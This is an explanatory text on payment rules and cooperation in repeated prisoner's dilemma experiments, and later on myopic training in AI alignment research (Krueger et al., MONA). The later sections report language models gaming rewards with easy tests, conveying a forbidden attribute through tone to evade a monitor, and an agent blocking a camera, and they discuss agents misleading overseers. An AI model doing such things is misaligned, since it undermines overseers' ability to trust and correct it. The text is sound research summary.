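A few seconds of delay matter little to people in experiments, because they usually collect all their money at the end of the session. The experimenter can instead choose which rounds to pay for. In *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012) compared three payment rules for games that end at random: paying for every round, only the last round, or one randomly drawn round.

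Paying for the last round alone might seem to make players short-sighted, but it has the same effect on a risk-neutral player as paying for everything. With a continuation probability of δ, the game continues t − 1 times and then stops with probability (1 − δ)δ^(t−1), which is the chance that round t is the last. The expected payment is therefore

(1 − δ)·[r(1) + δ·r(2) + δ²·r(3) + …].

The sum in brackets is the expected payment when every round counts, because round t takes place with probability δ^(t−1). The factor 1 − δ reduces the expected payment from every strategy in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which strategy is best. The experimenter can offset the reduction by raising the stakes.

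The same argument holds in the middle of a game. Whatever round a player has reached, it is the last with probability 1 − δ, and the next round is the last with probability δ(1 − δ). The next round's payoff therefore has δ times the weight of the current one, as with a discount factor of δ.

Drawing the paid round at random changes the weight of each round. If the game lasts N rounds, each has a 1/N chance of being drawn. Round one takes place in every game, and in the shortest games it is the only round or one of a few. A late round takes place only in long games, where it is one of many that could be drawn. The table gives the weight of each round at the start of a game with δ = 0.75.

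| Payment rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Last round only | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| One round at random | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the first two rows, each round's weight is three quarters of the previous round's. In the third row, round two has less than half the weight of round one. The ratio between successive weights then rises toward 0.75, so the distortion is greatest at the start of the game.

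This can change whether cooperation or defection earns more. Suppose a partner plays grim trigger, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and δ = 0.6. If only the last round counts, a player who always cooperates can expect 3 points and one who always defects 2.6. If the paid round is drawn at random, the cooperator can still expect 3 points, but the defector can expect 3.44. With random selection, cooperation is worthwhile only when δ is above about 0.72, compared with 0.5 under the other two payment rules.

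None of the three rules is equivalent to per-round reward, which would give later rounds no weight. Even with a random draw, later rounds together have slightly more weight than round one when δ = 0.75. A player's incentives depend on whether a move can affect a payoff that may still count, so a player paid for only one round may still have good reason to protect later payoffs.

Sherstyuk and colleagues report that experiments with randomly ending prisoner's dilemmas supported these predictions, including that players would be biased towards the present when paid for a random round. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games* (2011), paying for every round appeared to make players the most far-sighted, although in theory paying for only the last round should work equally well.

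The two rules are equivalent only for players who are indifferent to risk. If an extra dollar means less to a player who has already earned a lot, paying for every round makes the later rounds of a long game matter less to that player, because their payoffs add to a larger total. When only the last round is paid, payoffs from different rounds are never added together, so the formula still holds with each payoff replaced by its value to the player. *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games* argues that paying for all rounds, or for a random one, typically gives players different preferences from those the experimenter intended.

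### Random and fixed endings

When a longer game produces more cooperation, it may be because players expect retaliation, or simply because they expect to meet the same partner more often. To separate these explanations, Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of the same expected length. Some lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. In others, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The continuation probability was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so these games also lasted one, two or four rounds on average.

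The participants were 390 students in Los Angeles, who earned money for every round. No two played more than one game together, and the experimenter arranged the pairs so that a player's behaviour couldn't influence anyone that player would meet later. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games of each treatment, when most of the learning happened.

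| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10 | – | – | – |
| Exactly two rounds | 13 | 7 | – | – |
| Random, two rounds on average | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

Players cooperated more when the game ended at random than when its length was fixed. This was true even in round one, when the expected number of rounds was the same for both. In the last round of a four-round game, players cooperated about as rarely as people who met only once. They cooperated more than three times as often in the fourth round of a game that might continue.

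Payoffs affected cooperation as the theory predicts. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, both with T = 100 and S = 10. The first had R = 65 and P = 35, and the second had R = 75 and P = 45. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability δ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. When δ was 1/2, which is high enough only for the second set, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second.

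People also learned from experience. In one-round games, about 26 per cent cooperated at first, but only 5 to 7 per cent did by the tenth game. Cooperation in four-round games fell from 32 to 21 per cent. With a continuation probability of 3/4, it dipped after the first game and then recovered, ending at 46 per cent. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of similar experiments, likewise finds cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium.

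As Dal Bó points out, these records don't reveal how many of the cooperators were reciprocal.

Continuation probability and discounting are nearly interchangeable in theory, but people respond to them differently. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) created the same discount rate by several methods, some of which made the games longer. When players expected longer games, they defected more and used grim trigger less, even though the weight on future payoffs was the same. Raising the continuation probability in an experiment may therefore affect behaviour by changing the number of rounds as well as the weight on future payoffs.

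### Doubts about the partner

At a continuation probability of 3/4, both of Dal Bó's payoff sets allow a cooperative equilibrium, yet fewer than half the players cooperated in round one, possibly because they doubted that their partners would. If a player can choose only grim trigger or always defecting, grim trigger earns at least as much as always defecting only if the partner chooses grim trigger with a probability of at least 31 per cent for the first set and 35 per cent for the second. These thresholds come from the same calculation as for the Q-learners of Kasberger and colleagues.

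Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, used payoffs for which this figure is 33 per cent, also with δ = 0.75. Each participant played 20 games and was paid only for the last round of two games chosen at random. By the final five games, 50 per cent of players cooperated in round one, close to Dal Bó's 46 per cent with payment for every round. The comparison is only rough because the payoffs, participants and amount of practice differed, but paying for a single round evidently didn't make people behave as if no more rounds would follow.

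The experimenters then put players in groups of four, with the same payoffs, payment rule and continuation probability. A cooperator now did well only if all three others cooperated, which raised the required probability that each would cooperate to 69 per cent. Only 3.5 per cent of players cooperated in round one. When Vespa and colleagues let such groups exchange messages before the game, initial cooperation rose to 95 per cent. The weight on future rounds was the same in all these conditions, so the players' confidence in one another must have changed.

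Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about the opponent's strategy. They told 100 students that their opponent was a computer program playing grim trigger, tested their understanding of it, and showed them the program's coming move before each choice. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15, so always cooperating earns more than always defecting when δ is above one half. At δ = 0.7, a player can expect 250 points from always cooperating and 190 from always defecting. At δ = 0.1, the expected totals are 83 and 123.

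Each student played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities. Cooperation in round one rose from 9.5 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. Using estimates from earlier experiments in which people played each other, Duffy and colleagues calculate that cooperation among inexperienced players would have risen only from 45.5 to 56 per cent over the same range. People respond much more strongly to the continuation probability when they know how their partner will react.

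Participants were paid for all the points they earned in six randomly selected games, one at each continuation probability. Selecting whole games, unlike selecting single rounds, does not change the relative weights of the rounds within a game.

Even with a known partner, many students didn't play the best reply. They cooperated in 48 per cent of opening rounds, although the best policy was to cooperate in 33 per cent. Just over half of the students cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which can only lose points against a program that always defects once its partner has defected. About a quarter did so in three or more games.

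Other students made the opposite mistake and defected after a cooperative start, although the chance of another round never changed. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these students were trying to guess which round would be the last and take advantage of it. Students who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning earned more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting, but they were more likely to try to guess when the game would end.

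## Tests of whether short-horizon training yields short-sighted agents

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, want agents to be short-sighted. They worry that an agent that gives up reward now for influence later might, for example, mislead the people who evaluate it. Training with γ = 0 does not reward an agent for such a sacrifice, but the trained agent may still act as if the future mattered. One test for this uses the prisoner's dilemma.

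### A dilemma between an agent and its past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can change their own future inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by learning its users' tastes or by making those tastes more predictable. To find out which learners do the second, they designed a game in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

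| Agent's previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The game is therefore equivalent to a donation game against tit-for-tat, with b = 1 and c = 0.5, and half a point subtracted from every payoff. Steady cooperation earns 0 points a round and steady defection earns −0.5. Cooperation is the best policy when γ is above one half, but at γ = 0 the agent should defect. An agent passes the test if it mostly defects and fails if it mostly cooperates. The agent sees nothing before it moves, so it can learn to cooperate but not to reciprocate.

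Agents trained at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems:

1. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the game and each with γ = 0.
2. After a fixed interval, the trainer ranks them by their reward in the interval's last round.
3. The trainer overwrites the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth.
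4. It slightly changes the learning rates, and training continues.

With large populations and short intervals, the agents often failed the test, although each learner's own updates still counted only the current round.

The ranking favours learners whose earlier actions improved their later rewards. A learner that has cooperated throughout an interval earns 0 in the last round, while one that has defected throughout earns −0.5. Each learner's own training pushes it towards defection, but the trainer keeps copying those that have moved least towards it. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to keep cooperating, and short intervals give the trainer more opportunities to copy it.

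Agents also failed with an interval of one round, where the ranking covered no later reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defection. The defector earns 0.5 in that round, and the trainer copies it over one of the others. In the next round the original defector earns −0.5, because its previous move was a defection, while the new copy earns 0.5. If neither changes its move, both earn −0.5 in the following round. The three cooperators still earn 0, so the trainer starts to replace the defectors with cooperators. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and that earlier move raises its rank.

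To tell the two explanations apart, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the policy to increase the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

In another version, they used no outer process. A Q-learner with γ = 0 and 10 per cent exploration ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs when it started with cooperation as its previous move and one invented memory of a poor result from defecting. Without this start, it always came to defect. The Q-learner averages the rewards it received with each move, and it tends to repeat its moves, so cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −0.5. The learner therefore credits its current move with the effect of its previous one, even though it doesn't value future rewards.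 In the runs that failed, its estimates for the two moves stayed almost equal, as they did for the learners of Geng and colleagues in a one-shot game.

### Moving learners between games

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the game after each round. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating raises a rival's rank instead of the cooperator's. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level seen without population-based training, and every Q-learner passed the test. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

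Swapping works by breaking the link between a learner's moves and its own later rewards. In a game with partners, the equivalent would be giving each player a new partner every round, which would also remove any reason to reciprocate.

The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where the articles that the recommender showed changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only at accuracies above 60 per cent. Swapping 20 recommenders between copies of the service had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies' user populations drift apart, so a recommender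 may need to behave differently in each copy.

### Reward for one step plus an overseer's approval

An agent with no foresight is of little use for tasks that take many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose letting an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The score of each step is

payoff of this step + overseer's approval of this step

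and the agent trains on that score with γ = 0. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's later prospects. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers, describes it as a human's sense of whether an action is generally good. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed formula, but it must not base its approval on what the action actually led to.

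The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this differs from both per-round and cumulative reward. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the partner plays tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. The overseer estimates the value of later rounds with γ = 0.9, assuming the agent will play them well.

| Scoring | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Per-round reward | 3 | 5 |
| Cumulative reward, γ = 0.9 | 30 | 29.3 |
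| Payoff plus approval, overseer expects tit-for-tat | 3 + 27 = 30 | 5 + 24.3 = 29.3 |
| Payoff plus approval, overseer expects constant cooperation | 3 + 45 = 48 | 5 + 45 = 50 |

An agent with an accurate overseer learns the same policy as it would from cumulative reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for any task in which approval equals the true value of the best play afterwards. They also prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from there, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the last row, the overseer wrongly believes that the partner will never retaliate, so the agent learns to defect, and the points it later loses don't correct the error. Under cumulative reward, the agent could learn about retaliation from those losses.

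Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way its designers would not want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that achieve little on their own. If training scores each step separately, the first step gets no credit for making the second one possible.

### Three experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for the code that followed, and the model learned to write correct but very easy tests that poor code could pass. MONA used the same rewards but credited each step only with its own reward. Models trained with MONA earned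 less measured reward, but their code did better on high-quality tests they had not seen. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method. They first had to prompt the model to write incorrect solutions, because it was already good at such problems, and they believe that this affected learning in subtle ways.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the text.

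Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the summary for a Welsh applicant, whom the model should accept, called the loan small relative to her income. The summary for an English applicant, whom it should reject, emphasised her low disposable income. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on applications, the score of the ordinarily trained models fell sharply. MONA models were unaffected, and they scored about as well as was possible without using nationality. The monitor probably contributed little to these results, because the models behaved much the same in one run where the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

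The third experiment varied the horizon in a small grid world. An agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the block falling in. The agent could score twice by first pushing another block in front of the camera. An agent with a horizon of one step didn't learn this trick, while agents with longer horizons did. When the experimenters made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. But even with very inaccurate approval, the experimenters could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

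The method works only if approval is independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen model completed each task, and the approval for a summary depended on the frozen model's decision. The summaries again conveyed nationality through their tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Each update still covered only one step, but the approval now reflected the result of the next step, which restored the incentive.

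MONA also misses good strategies that are hard to understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. They therefore don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't stop hacks that need only a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that just returns the expected answers to its own tests.

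### An inconclusive test in repeated auctions

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the two kinds of scoring in a repeated game with two learners. The prisoner's dilemma experiments with language models did not include this comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could exchange comments. Each agent had a private limit for every auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. By design, each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions.

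With MONA, the agents learned from one auction at a time and settled into bidding up to their limits, as the researchers had expected. With ordinary training, they learned from the whole series, and the researchers expected them to cooperate by letting the bidder with the higher limit win for as little as a penny. The agents tried this, some by telling each other their limits and some by signalling them through the size of their opening bids. Their rewards rose while this lasted, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits.

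Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the learning set-up caused this result, since two agents were changing at once and the episodes were long. Mathematical analysis of two naive learners gives some reason to expect such a result, and Piche and colleagues' models also failed to cooperate under cumulative reward. The auctions therefore show only that a longer horizon wasn't enough in this case, not that the scoring made no difference.

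### The dispute over myopic training

In these experiments, "myopic" describes the training. Researchers on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, also use the word for the resulting agent. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Evan Hubinger and a co-author call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it gives no weight to the future. Their main example is an agent that imitates a human. A perfect imitator would do only what the human would do, and would never imitate badly now to make its later task easier.

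In *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski (2019) describes myopic training as preparing an agent to play each round as if it were the only one, even though other players may learn its strategy and respond. His example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver known for going straight can make others swerve, but training that scores one round at a time ignores this advantage.

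Demski argues that much learning is myopic by default. Suppose one part of a neural network gives a slightly worse answer now in order to make a later question easier. Training penalizes that part for the worse answer but splits the reward for the later answer among all the parts that help to produce it. Training therefore tends to weaken the part that gave the worse answer. Context swapping relies on the same principle, since it passes the benefit to another learner. Population-based training defeats it by copying whole policies, which keeps the penalized part together with the parts that benefited.

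Demski also warns that a training process that doesn't account for the future can still produce agents that care about it. A network might develop its own planner, with goals that extend beyond the current question, and still give the answers that training rewards.

Even an agent that cares only about the present may cooperate with its later self. The forum version of Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that reduces an agent's reward now and benefits its successor. If the agent knows that its predecessor reasoned the same way, then on pressing the button it can infer that its predecessor pressed too and that it is receiving the benefit. In Krueger and colleagues' game, an agent that reasoned like this would expect a reward of 0 from cooperating and −0.5 from defecting, so it would cooperate at γ = 0. The argument depends on the two agents reasoning alike, not on retaliation,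 so it gives no reason to cooperate with a partner that reasons differently.

Richard Ngo criticised myopic training in 2020. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise his concern, a model may learn to optimise for itself even if its training doesn't reward long-term results. Critics of the approach also object that approval can itself reward long-term plans. Let M be the score that a myopic agent receives for a move, including approval. For any M and any γ, one can construct a reward for each round,

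R = M − γ · (highest M in the next situation),

such that M is the cumulative score of making that move and playing optimally afterwards. In the tit-for-tat example, the scores of 30 and 29.3 turn back into the ordinary payoffs. For cooperation, 30 − 0.9 × 30 = 3. For defection, the highest score in the next situation is 27, and 29.3 − 0.9 × 27 = 5. The same policy is therefore best under myopic training on M and under far-sighted training on R, and in both cases an agent might find it by planning ahead.

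The critics add that an overseer has to predict a plan's effects well enough to approve its first step. If the plan would mislead the overseer, predicting it in detail might also mislead them. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith makes the related argument that training on short episodes to produce long-term optimisation makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, just as training on long episodes does.

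Farquhar and colleagues answer that under cumulative reward, a hack can succeed without anyone seeing why its early steps matter, whereas under MONA, an early step earns nothing extra unless it looks useful to the overseer in advance. They also argue that judging a plan is easier than devising one, so the overseer needn't be as good at planning as the agent. They concede that the agent still has a reason to make its current step look better than it is, and that removing the reward for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it won't occur.

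The equivalence holds for a fixed M, so it doesn't contradict this answer. The two sides disagree about whether an overseer can judge steps well enough to train a capable agent without being misled. The experiments support Farquhar and colleagues in two-step tasks and a simple grid world, but none involved an agent that could outplan its overseer.

### What short-horizon training does to reciprocity

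An agent that cooperates with a reciprocal partner accepts less reward now because of what the move makes possible later, and so does an agent that takes the first step of a multi-step hack. Training with γ = 0 removes the incentive for both, because it gives no weight to later benefits, whether or not the designers want them.

An overseer can selectively restore the incentive to cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains an agent at most 2 points in the current round. If the overseer adds 3 points for cooperating in the opening round or after the partner has cooperated, and nothing for cooperating after a defection, an agent with γ = 0 does best to play tit-for-tat. It needs no bonus to retaliate, because defecting already earns more in the current round. But the overseer specified this strategy through the bonuses, so the agent didn't discover it from the game.

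A slightly longer horizon may be enough instead. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts payoffs for a fixed number of steps and uses approval for the rest. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that counts two rounds without discounting does better by cooperating, as in the three-round example of credit rules. Such an agent could learn about retaliation from its own payoffs and would still get no credit for plans whose rewards come only much later. This doesn't fully rule out longer plans, because an agent might begin one by accident if its first steps also earn rewards within two rounds.

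Choosing among trained programs can restore an incentive to cooperate without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains several programs at γ = 0 against tit-for-tat and keeps the one with the most points over a long match. A program that has learned to defect every time averages 1 point a round, while one that still cooperates at random in a fifth of the rounds averages 1.56. The developer will keep the second, although it has learned less of what its training rewarded. Against this partner, selection favours more cooperation, whether or not it is reciprocal. With a varied set of opponents, as in Harper and colleagues' tournaments, choosing programs by total points can also favour reciprocity.
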